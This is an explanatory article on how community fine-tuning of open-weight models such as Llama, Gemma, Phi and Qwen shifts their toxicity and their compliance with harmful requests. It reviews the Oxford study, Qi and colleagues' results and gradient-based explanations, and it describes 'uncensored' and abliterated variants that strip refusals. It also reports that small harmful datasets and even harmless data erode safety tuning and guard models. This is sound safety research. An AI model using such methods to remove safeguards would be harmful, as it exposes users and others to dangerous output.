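# Community fine-tuning of open-weight models and its unpredictable effect on harmful output

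## Open weights, fine-tuning and how harmful output is counted

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight language model. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Companies, researchers and hobbyists often fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset of their own. Many publish the results, mainly on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets.

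The developer of an open-weight model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and tests it before release. Those tests apply to the published weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the resulting variant may produce harmful output more or less often than its parent, even if its maker used only harmless data. Researchers have been studying how large these changes are, what causes them and whether they can be prevented.

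### From the developer to a stranger's variant

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 is convenient to follow because Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped its descendants in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

Like other language models, it starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through a network and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) better. Formally, training lowers the loss

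$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives it. The product is a pretrained model, which continues text and does little else. If the text is a request for a phishing email, the continuation might be the email, or three more requests in the same style, or a forum quarrel about spam. Nothing in this stage aims at refusal. The developer knows what went into the training text, and outsiders increasingly do not. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

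The developer then turns the pretrained model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful ones. This typically begins with supervised fine-tuning. The training data are now pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, and the loss is the same as above but computed only over the response tokens. Some pairs consist of a harmful request and a polite refusal.

Preference tuning usually follows. Here each prompt comes with two responses, and a person or another model has marked one of them, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. One approach fits a separate reward model to these judgements and then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded responses more likely. A simpler approach, direct preference optimization, works on the pairs themselves and lowers

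$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The bracket grows when the better response has gained probability relative to the worse one. If the better response to a request for malware is a refusal, refusals of that kind become more likely.

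Safety tuning, the part of training that targets harmful output, changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. A company that runs a chatbot can put filters around the model, but a person who downloads the weights can leave any filter out.

When a developer releases a model, it knows more about the model's safety than anyone else. It knows what the safety data contained, which prompts the testers tried and how often the model refused. It publishes the weights with a model card, the description on the model's page. After that, it can see how often people download the model, but not what they train it on.

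In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, which are copies that store each weight at lower numerical precision to fit on smaller hardware. Only two of the fine-tunes, and none of the quantizations, had descendants of their own. The other 128 models therefore all descend from one of those two fine-tunes, so they started from weights that its maker had already changed.

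The maker of a variant knows their own dataset and purpose but rarely has the parent's safety data. They may never have checked whether the new model still refuses anything, since Hugging Face does not require a safety test before publication. Someone who downloads the variant has its name, perhaps a tag naming the parent, and perhaps a model card. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models on the site. Models with recorded relatives nearly always had one, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Parent and child had different licences in 15% of pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which lists forbidden uses.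 When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such list.

So it can easily happen that nobody, the maker included, knows how a given variant responds to harmful requests.

### Low-rank adaptation

People who make variants use the same supervised and preference methods as developers, with far less money. Updating every weight of a model with seven billion parameters takes a lot of memory, because the training software must store a gradient and usually two running averages for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

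Take one weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of this class. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and the maker chooses it. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 parameters, against 16,777,216 in $W$ itself. That is less than 0.8%. (Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling constant.) Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, which means that the variant begins as an exact copy of its parent and moves away from it step by step.

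The maker can add $BA$ into $W$ and publish a complete model, or publish only $A$ and $B$ as an adapter that users load on top of the parent. At two bytes per number, the adapter for this one matrix is about 260 kilobytes, and the full matrix is about 34 megabytes.

A LoRA fine-tune can change every entry of $W$, because the product $BA$ is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Rank 16 limits the correction to at most 16 independent directions, but it doesn't limit how far the weights can move along them. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't imply that the fine-tune changes behaviour only a little.

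### Toxicity rate and compliance rate

Studies of variants mostly boil harmful output down to one of two numbers, and these can move independently of each other.

The toxicity rate is the share of a model's outputs that a classifier scores as abusive or hateful. A researcher gives the model $N$ prompts, collects an output $y_i$ for each, and passes the outputs to a classifier $c$, a model that has learned from human-labelled examples of abusive and ordinary text. With a cut-off $\tau$, often 0.5,

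$$\text{toxicity rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,c(y_i) \ge \tau\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The prompts need not ask for anything bad. Quite ordinary sentence openings will do, since the aim is to find out how often abuse turns up.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils instead of refusing. The researcher needs $M$ requests $x_j$ that the model ought to refuse, and a judge $J$, today usually another language model, that reads each request together with the response:

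$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,J(x_j, y_j) = \text{fulfilled}\,]$$

Some papers call the compliance rate the attack success rate. Others report the refusal rate, which is one minus the compliance rate if every response is counted as either compliance or refusal.

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that impersonates a bank and gets the recipient to type in a password. A competent answer would politely thank the customer for their patience, mention an unusual sign-in and offer a link. A toxicity classifier should not flag this text, because nothing in it is toxic, but a judge that is also given the request should label it as fulfilled. If an instruct model fulfils 5 of 100 such requests and a fine-tuned variant fulfils 80, the compliance rate rises from 5% to 80%, while the toxicity rate could be zero for both.

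Fine-tuning can also raise a model's toxicity rate without raising its compliance rate. For example, a variant trained on rough forum chat might answer a question about bread with a slur but still refuse to write a phishing email. A result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other, and the claim that "fine-tuning made the model less harmful" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

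Developers want to know the difference in compliance rate, in percentage points, between a variant and its parent on the same prompts with the same settings. A pretrained parent has no safety tuning to lose, so comparing its variant with the family's instruct model would wrongly attribute to fine-tuning a gap that existed before it. A model can also get a low compliance rate by refusing everything, so careful studies add a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Errors by the classifier or judge that assigns the labels affect both rates.

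### How many variants there are

Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, including image, speech and other models as well as language models. The site had 1.86 million when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot in 2025. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, the total rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by about 2,500 models a day.

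The share of them that der
ives from other models is harder to determine. In the 2025 snapshot, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links, or roughly one for every ten models. This is a minimum, because links are recorded only when uploaders declare the parent model, and the figure excludes adapters, quantizations and merges (models that combine the weights of two or more others without further training). Their counts also imply that about one in five recorded fine-tunes has a parent that is itself a fine-tune, although some of those parents will be developers' own instruct models. The longest lineages span nearly 40 generations.

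The best figures on modification methods weight models by downloads. Longpre and colleagues had annotators go through the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models in all. In 2025, quantized models accounted for 12.2% of these downloads, up from 3.8% the year before. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, accounted for 8.8%, and merging for 1.3%. These shares cover models of every type and measure only downloads. The mix among all uploaded variants could be quite different, and nobody seems to have published a good recent count of it.

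It is much clearer which model family people modify most. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted new derivatives that name one of them as parent, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads that only convert a model to a file format for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The French company Mistral had 57% in December 2023. An audit of community variants therefore depends heavily on when the auditors drew their sample. A sample from late 2024 would contain many variants of Meta's Llama, while one from 2026 would be mostly Qwen.

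Absolute counts vary with the definition of a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Its summer report in August, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Google was second with 82,506, and Qwen's total was 4.7 times Llama's, which puts Llama at about 32,000. That same month, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen (Fortune, 2026). The newest figure is more than 170,000, from Hugging Face's fall report as cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The two August figures differ by a factor of two, so it seems best to treat any single number as an order of magnitude.

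According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of them drew 99.2% of all downloads. A random sample of variants will therefore consist largely of models that almost nobody runs, and the average change in safety across uploads may differ greatly from the change users encounter. Some variants are widely downloaded, including ones whose makers deliberately removed refusals. On the October page, an "uncensored" variant of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

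## The Oxford study of toxicity in community-tuned models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, seem to have produced the first toxicity figures for popular community variants. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, they compared twelve variants from Hugging Face with the instruct models they were built from. They also measured how the developers' own tuning affects toxicity, and how further tuning on a harmless dataset then affects it. The paper appeared in October 2024, and they presented it that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Earlier, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, had attacked some published variants with prompts designed to get round refusals and found them generally easier to break than their parent models.

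### Models, prompts and scoring

The Oxford researchers started from six small models: Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2B and its successor Gemma-2-2B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. For each, they tested the instruct model, one variant they trained themselves and two published by other people. They also tested the pretrained versions of the four Llama and Gemma models, bringing the total to 28. Microsoft had not released pretrained versions of Phi.

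To pick the community variants, the researchers searched Hugging Face for each instruct model and sorted the results by monthly downloads. They excluded quantizations, which held many of the top places, and anything that did not run in Transformers, the standard software library for such models. The popularity of the twelve variants varied widely. They had about 64,000 downloads in total in the month before 23 September 2024, but a Chinese-language variant of Llama-3.1 accounted for 41,263 of those, and one variant of Phi-3 had 16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 3.9 million.

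Each model received the same 2,400 prompts. Two thousand came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of sentences taken from web pages and cut in half. The first half, about twelve tokens on average, is the prompt, which the model has to continue. Hawkins and colleagues drew 1,000 of these prompts at random and chose another 1,000 that scored above 0.75 for "severe toxicity". The last 400 prompts deal with race, age, gender and religion, 100 for each. They come from *CEB* (2024), a fairness benchmark that used GPT-4 to select prompts likely to draw out stereotypes or abuse and then refine them.

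The severe prompts make up 42% of the set, but they produced more than half of the flagged outputs in each of the 28 models. Even the thousand random prompts are more toxic than ordinary web text, because Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. A total of 6% therefore doesn't mean that 6% of everyday exchanges with a model would contain abuse, but the figures are useful for comparing models with each other.

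The researchers cut off every output at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, and set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Each prompt therefore has one output, and a second run should give the same text.

A small classifier then scored each output from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had trained it over four rounds in *Learning from the Worst*. In each round, annotators wrote posts meant to fool the current version, and the team retrained it on those posts. The share of posts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last. The final version correctly classified 95% of the hateful items and 93% of the harmless ones in HateCheck, a separate set of short test sentences.

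The classifier labels text as toxic only if it contains "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as ethnic origin or religion, so swearing at nobody in particular should not count. Gehman and colleagues had scored their prompts with Google's Perspective tool, which checks for any rude or disrespectful comment. Many of the severe prompts are therefore offensive in a broader sense than the one the classifier applies to the continuations.

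For comparing two models, Hawkins and colleagues used the continuous scores and not just the share above 0.5. They assumed that the score of output $i$ from model $j$ follows a t-distribution,

$$y_{ij} \sim t(\nu, \mu_j, \sigma_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of that model's scores, $\sigma_j$ their spread, and $\nu$ determines how heavy the tails are. Starting from weak prior assumptions about $\mu$ and $\sigma$, they estimated a probability distribution for the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ by simulation. If the interval holding most of that distribution excludes zero, they call the difference credible. They preferred this to an ordinary significance test because, with thousands of outputs, a practically trivial difference can easily come out as significant, and because converting scores to yes or no throws information away.

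Most outputs should score near 0 and a few near 1, and a heavy-tailed distribution treats those few as outliers, so the fitted $\mu$ mostly reflects the harmless outputs. A credible difference in $\mu$ is therefore not quite the same as a credible difference in toxicity rate, though the paper interprets it that way.

### Developers' tuning and one pass over Dolly

In the first comparison, Hawkins and colleagues checked that developers' tuning lowers toxicity. In the second, they trained each of the six instruct models further on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers from the data-software company Databricks. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarizing text, and it contains no intentionally toxic material. They trained with LoRA for one epoch (a single pass over the data) on a modest T4 graphics processor through Google's Colab service, a setup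 that a hobbyist could use.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruct | Instruct, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The instruct model had a credibly lower toxicity rate than the pretrained one in all four families that have both. The size of the reduction varied a lot. Google's tuning cut Gemma-2-2B's toxic outputs by about 90%, while Meta's cut Llama-2's by about a third.

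The overall drop in Llama-2's toxic outputs after Meta's tuning came entirely from the severe prompts, where the share of toxic outputs fell from 15.2% to 7.8%. On the other 1,400 prompts, the percentages work out to 68 toxic outputs before tuning and 72 after, and on the gender prompts the rate rose from 7% to 15%.

After fine-tuning on Dolly, five of the six models had toxicity rates 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points higher than before, and all five differences were credible. Gemma-2B changed most. Its rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on severe prompts and from 0.5% to 3.7% on random prompts, so the increase wasn't confined to the worst inputs. Its rate ended up well above that of Google's pretrained model, which has had no safety tuning.

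Llama-2 was the exception. The paper's text gives the model's decrease as 0.1 points, but the tables show a fall from 6.3% to 5.8%, and the rates for the separate groups of prompts add up to the same totals. The difference was not statistically credible in either case.

Five of the six Dolly variants have "4bit" in their names, which suggests that the researchers trained them on compressed weights and compared them with uncompressed parents. Compression could therefore explain some of the change, but probably not much, since the rate for Phi-3.5-mini, the one model without the label, also rose from 3.9% to 6.4%.

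### Return to the pretrained rate, or convergence on a new one

Hawkins and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause and leave both for future work. The model may forget its safety tuning, in which case its toxicity rate should move back towards the pretrained model's. Or it may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case different models fine-tuned on the same dataset should end up with about the same toxicity rate, whatever their starting rates. The tables in their paper allow a rough test of each guess.

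Take forgetting first. For the four models with a known pretrained rate, one can ask what fraction of the developer's reduction Dolly undid:

$$R = \frac{\text{rate after Dolly} - \text{instruct rate}}{\text{pretrained rate} - \text{instruct rate}}$$

A full return to the pretrained rate gives $R = 1$. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B are both at about 0.9, which is consistent with forgetting. Gemma-2B is at about 2 because its rate rose twice as far as a full return required. Llama-2 is slightly below zero because its rate moved away from the pretrained rate. If forgetting were the explanation, the models should also return to their old order. Of the four, Llama-2 had the highest pretrained rate and Gemma-2B the lowest, but after fine-tuning on Dolly, Gemma-2B has the highest rate and Llama-2 the lowest.

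Convergence is a somewhat better guess. The six instruct models had toxicity rates between 0.6% and 6.3% before tuning on Dolly and between 5.8% and 8.8% afterwards. The standard deviation across models fell by about half, from 2.1 to 1.1 points. Convergence can also explain why Llama-2 changed so little, since it started at 6.3%. If Dolly pulls every model towards a rate of 6% or 7%, a model that starts there should barely change.

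But the two guesses predict nearly the same numbers here. The four known pretrained rates run from 5.0% to 9.2% and average 7.1%, while the six rates after Dolly average 6.8%. Models that lost their safety tuning completely would have rates in roughly the same range as the Dolly variants, so one would expect forgetting to narrow the spread too. The evidence against forgetting comes from two models, Gemma-2B and Llama-2, each trained once. The second guess also concerns continued training, and one epoch may be too short to reach an end point. Settling this would take at least two datasets that differ in tone, several training runs for each, and a check on whether the final rates group by dataset or by parent model.

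A later experiment addresses the question more directly, though it measured the compliance rate rather than toxicity. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B, a small instruct model from Meta, write new answers to Dolly's questions. They then trained the model on its own answers, in five runs with different random seeds. Its compliance rate rose far less than after training on Dolly's human answers. After one epoch it was below the starting value, and with more training it ended only slightly above it. Further training alone is evidently not enough to do the damage, and the answers have to differ from what the model would have written anyway.

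That looks like a point for learning from new data, but it's a weaker one than it seems. When answers $y$ are sampled from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient at the start of training is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

So at first the training does not push the weights in any consistent direction. Because the model is learning nothing new, the training is unlikely to overwrite its safety tuning.

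### Twelve community variants

The third comparison covers variants that other people had published. The table gives the toxicity rates for all prompts and for the severe prompts alone. The variants' purposes are mostly guesses based on their names.

| Instruct parent | Variant | Likely purpose | Parent, all prompts | Variant, all prompts | Change (points) | Severe prompts, parent to variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
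| Llama-2-7B | chat_uncensored | removing refusals | 6.3% | 10.0% | +3.7 | 7.8% to 15.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | chat-hf-guanaco | general chat | 6.3% | 6.0% | −0.3 | 7.8% to 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SauerkrautLM-8b-Instruct | German | 4.1% | 4.0% | −0.1 | 7.2% to 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese-Chat | Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% | +1.4 | 7.2% to 10.2% |
| Gemma-2B | customer-support | customer service | 1.1% | 2.4% | +1.3 | 1.5% to 3.7% |
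| Gemma-2B | SFT-D1_chosen-orca | general instructions | 1.1% | 6.7% | +5.6 | 1.5% to 11.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | abliterated | removing refusals | 0.6% | 0.8% | +0.2 | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | EZO-Common-T2 | unclear | 0.6% | 0.4% | −0.2 | 1.1% to 0.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO | preference tuning | 3.5% | 10.0% | +6.5 | 6.3% to 17.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | alpaca-style | text classification | 3.5% | 3.9% | +0.4 | 6.3% to 6.5% |
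| Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-3.5-mini-ITA | Italian | 3.9% | 4.8% | +0.9 | 6.8% to 8.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Borea-Jp | Japanese | 3.9% | 3.6% | −0.3 | 6.8% to 6.1% |

(For Borea-Jp, an appendix of the paper gives 3.8%, but the separate groups of prompts add up to 3.6%.)

Eight variants had a higher total toxicity rate than their parent and four had a lower one. None of the decreases exceeded 0.3 points, a difference that may well be chance, while three of the increases exceeded 3 points. The unpredictability in the total rates is therefore mostly about whether a variant's rate will rise and by how much.

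Nine of the twelve community variants changed by 1.4 points or less in either direction, whereas the smallest of the five increases after Dolly was 2.5 points. So a typical community variant in this sample was closer to its parent than the Dolly variants were to theirs. The available information is not enough to establish why, but the makers may have used fewer examples, gentler training settings, or data that looked more like the parent's own output.

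A variant's name is a poor guide to how toxic its output is. Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO has the highest rate of toxic output of all 28 models, higher than a variant called "uncensored". Yet the "ORPO" in its name refers to a method of preference tuning, the same kind of step that developers use to make their models safer.

Uncensored variants seem the easiest to predict, but only one of the two showed the expected rise in toxicity. The Llama-2 variant produced toxic text in 10.0% of cases, while the "abliterated" Gemma-2-2B did so in only 0.8%, hardly more than Google's original. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the makers may have used different datasets, but add that the documentation doesn't make this clear. The method may also explain the low figure, since abliteration usually means editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, without training the model on new text. Such a model may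 well answer harmful requests that its parent refused, but it hasn't been trained to produce abuse. Its compliance rate might have risen steeply without this showing up in a toxicity test.

The Llama-2 variant does have a known dataset, an unfiltered set of conversations called Wizard-Vicuna, which the variant's maker, georgesung, lists in *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*. But the Oxford researchers may have compared the variant with the wrong parent model. The model-hosting company Featherless, in *georgesung/llama2_7b_chat_uncensored*, describes it as a fine-tune of Llama-2 7B and doesn't mention Meta's chat version. If georgesung started from the pretrained model, the relevant change is from 9.2% to 10.0%, and one of the three large increases in the table mostly disappears.

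Over all 2,400 prompts, neither the German nor the Chinese variant of Llama-3.1 differed credibly from the parent, but both did on the severe prompts. There, the parent produced toxic output 7.2% of the time, the German variant 5.7% and the Chinese variant 10.2%. On the remaining 1,400 prompts, the German variant produced 39 toxic outputs and the parent 27, so whether the German variant looks safer than the parent depends on the prompts. The prompts were in English, so the results give little evidence of how either variant behaves in the language it was made for.

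Overall toxicity barely changed in the Guanaco variant of Llama-2, apparently because two large changes offset each other. Its rate of toxic outputs on severe prompts rose by 2.7 percentage points, but the number of toxic outputs on the 400 prompts about race, age, gender and religion fell from 44 to 13.

These results also offer a little evidence about forgetting. Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate ended at 0.4%, 0.8% or 6.0% depending on who fine-tuned it, and Phi-3-mini's at 3.9%, 6.6% or 10.0%. The fine-tuning data and recipe therefore have a large effect on a variant's toxicity, whatever the influence of the pretrained model.

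Hawkins and colleagues found no safety results in the Hugging Face documentation for any of the twelve variants. They recommend that makers test for relevant safety problems before and after fine-tuning and publish the results. They also recommend that users run their own tests where makers haven't.

### How far the results carry

The study demonstrates well that toxicity can change a lot without anyone intending it, but it is a limited description of community variants in general. Twelve models, two per parent, are too few to estimate reliably how often a large increase happens, and selecting models by downloads leaves out the many variants that almost nobody uses.

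The models are also small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and date from 2023 and 2024. The study doesn't include Qwen, which Lambert and Brand found to be by far the most modified family in 2026. Some evidence from a different measure suggests that the Dolly effect isn't limited to small models or to the three families in the study. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one epoch of fine-tuning on Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. The three models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1.

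Cutting outputs at 50 tokens probably makes the toxicity rates too low for long texts, because abuse that starts in the third paragraph never reaches the classifier. Testing at temperature 0 can also miss harmful output. Most people run chat models with some randomness, and a model whose most probable continuation is harmless may still produce a slur once in a few dozen attempts.

The results also depend on a single classifier, which was trained on posts written by people, not on the output of language models. Its false positives can't be very common for every model, because EZO-Common-T2 scored only 0.4%, but their rate may differ between models. Gehman and colleagues warn that such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. A variant that repeats the group named in the prompt more often than its parent does might therefore score as more toxic without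 being so. Hawkins and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

The researchers lacked full details of the community variants' training data and methods, so they can say that Moxoff's model is more toxic than Microsoft's, but not which part of the training caused the difference. The Dolly comparison doesn't have this problem, since the researchers ran the training themselves, but it covers only one dataset and one method.

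The paper discloses that Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and two of the six parent models are Google's. The results don't clearly favor the company. Its Gemma instruct models had the lowest toxicity rates of the six, but their rates also rose the most after fine-tuning on Dolly, by 7.7 and 5.4 points. The researchers have published their code and list the Dolly variants by name, so others can rerun the comparison with a different classifier or longer outputs.

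## Why harmless training data can change safety

Hawkins and colleagues found that one pass over Dolly made five of six models more toxic, but their experiment couldn't show why ordinary questions and answers would do this. Research on the causes has mostly measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity. A good starting point for an explanation is that the quantity fine-tuning minimizes doesn't include safety.

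### The training objective and the safety gradient

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the probability the model assigns to the answers in the dataset. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, fine-tuning can destroy the model's refusals without increasing the loss.

Refusals can still change, because they depend on the same weights. To work out the direction, take a set of harmful requests paired with refusals and call the model's loss on it $L_{\text{safe}}$. A low value means that refusals are probable. Ordinary fine-tuning never computes this loss, but a researcher can. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss at the current weights. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

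$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta') - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \;\approx\; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) \;=\; -\eta \; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

Whether a training step makes refusals more or less probable therefore depends on the data. It makes them more probable if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product is positive, and less probable if they point in broadly opposite directions.

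Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's safety loss even when the dataset contains nothing dangerous. Suppose a model had only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a safety gradient of $(-2, 1)$. Dataset A has the gradient $(3, 1)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient is $-6 + 1 = -5$, so one step on A raises the safety loss by 0.5. Dataset B has the gradient $(-1, 2)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient is $2 + 2 = 4$, so one step on B lowers the safety loss by 0.4.

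This approximation only works for small steps. The next term of the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{task}}^\top H g_{\text{task}}$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the safety loss. If the loss curves upwards with the same second derivative $c$ in every direction, this term adds $0.025c$ to the loss for dataset B. At $c = 16$ it cancels the predicted improvement, and if $c$ is larger, dataset B makes the model less safe.

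Curvature may also be part of the reason fine-tuning lowers safety more often than it raises it. Safety tuning lowers a model's safety loss. Near a minimum of that loss, the gradient is close to zero, and almost any sizeable change to the weights increases the loss.

Real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on harmful answers and used the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along that direction. As the distance grew from 0 to about 6, the safety score that a separate model gave the fine-tuned model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. After that the weights moved more slowly, yet the score fell below 1, so a gradient calculated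 at the start would have missed most of the drop.

The gradient argument shows that harmless data can change safety in either direction, but it doesn't explain why popular datasets so often reduce it.

### Early experiments with harmless data

Most later work builds on the experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's paid service. Their harmless datasets included Dolly and Stanford's Alpaca, a similar collection of general instructions. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. Each run lasted one epoch.

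The researchers sent the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, drawn from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The compliance rates below count only replies that scored 5.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
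| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.)

Openly harmful data did far more damage than harmless data. Five epochs on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5. But a person who trains on Alpaca isn't trying to remove refusals and has no particular reason to check whether the model still refuses.

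Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage to safety, but extra epochs on Alpaca did not reliably do so. Some kinds of request, including those about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, were consistently more affected than others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety data covered these topics less well, though an imbalance in the pretraining text could have the same effect.

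After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2's compliance rate rose from 0.6% to 12.1% here, whereas the Oxford study by Hawkins and colleagues found no credible change in its toxicity after training on the same dataset. One team trained all the weights and the other used LoRA, but the results are what one would expect if fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals without making its language more abusive.

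### Forgetting

The 2023 paper suggests two possible causes but tests neither. One is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, because a model trained on a dataset where every request gets an answer learns to answer. The other is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when new training changes the weights that skill relied on.

The most extreme example of what looks like forgetting comes from guard models, which developers train to recognize harmful prompts so that another system can block them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. It didn't comply with any either, because all of its replies were ambiguous, a kind of output the researchers describe as off-topic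 and incoherent. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts no longer formed separate groups.

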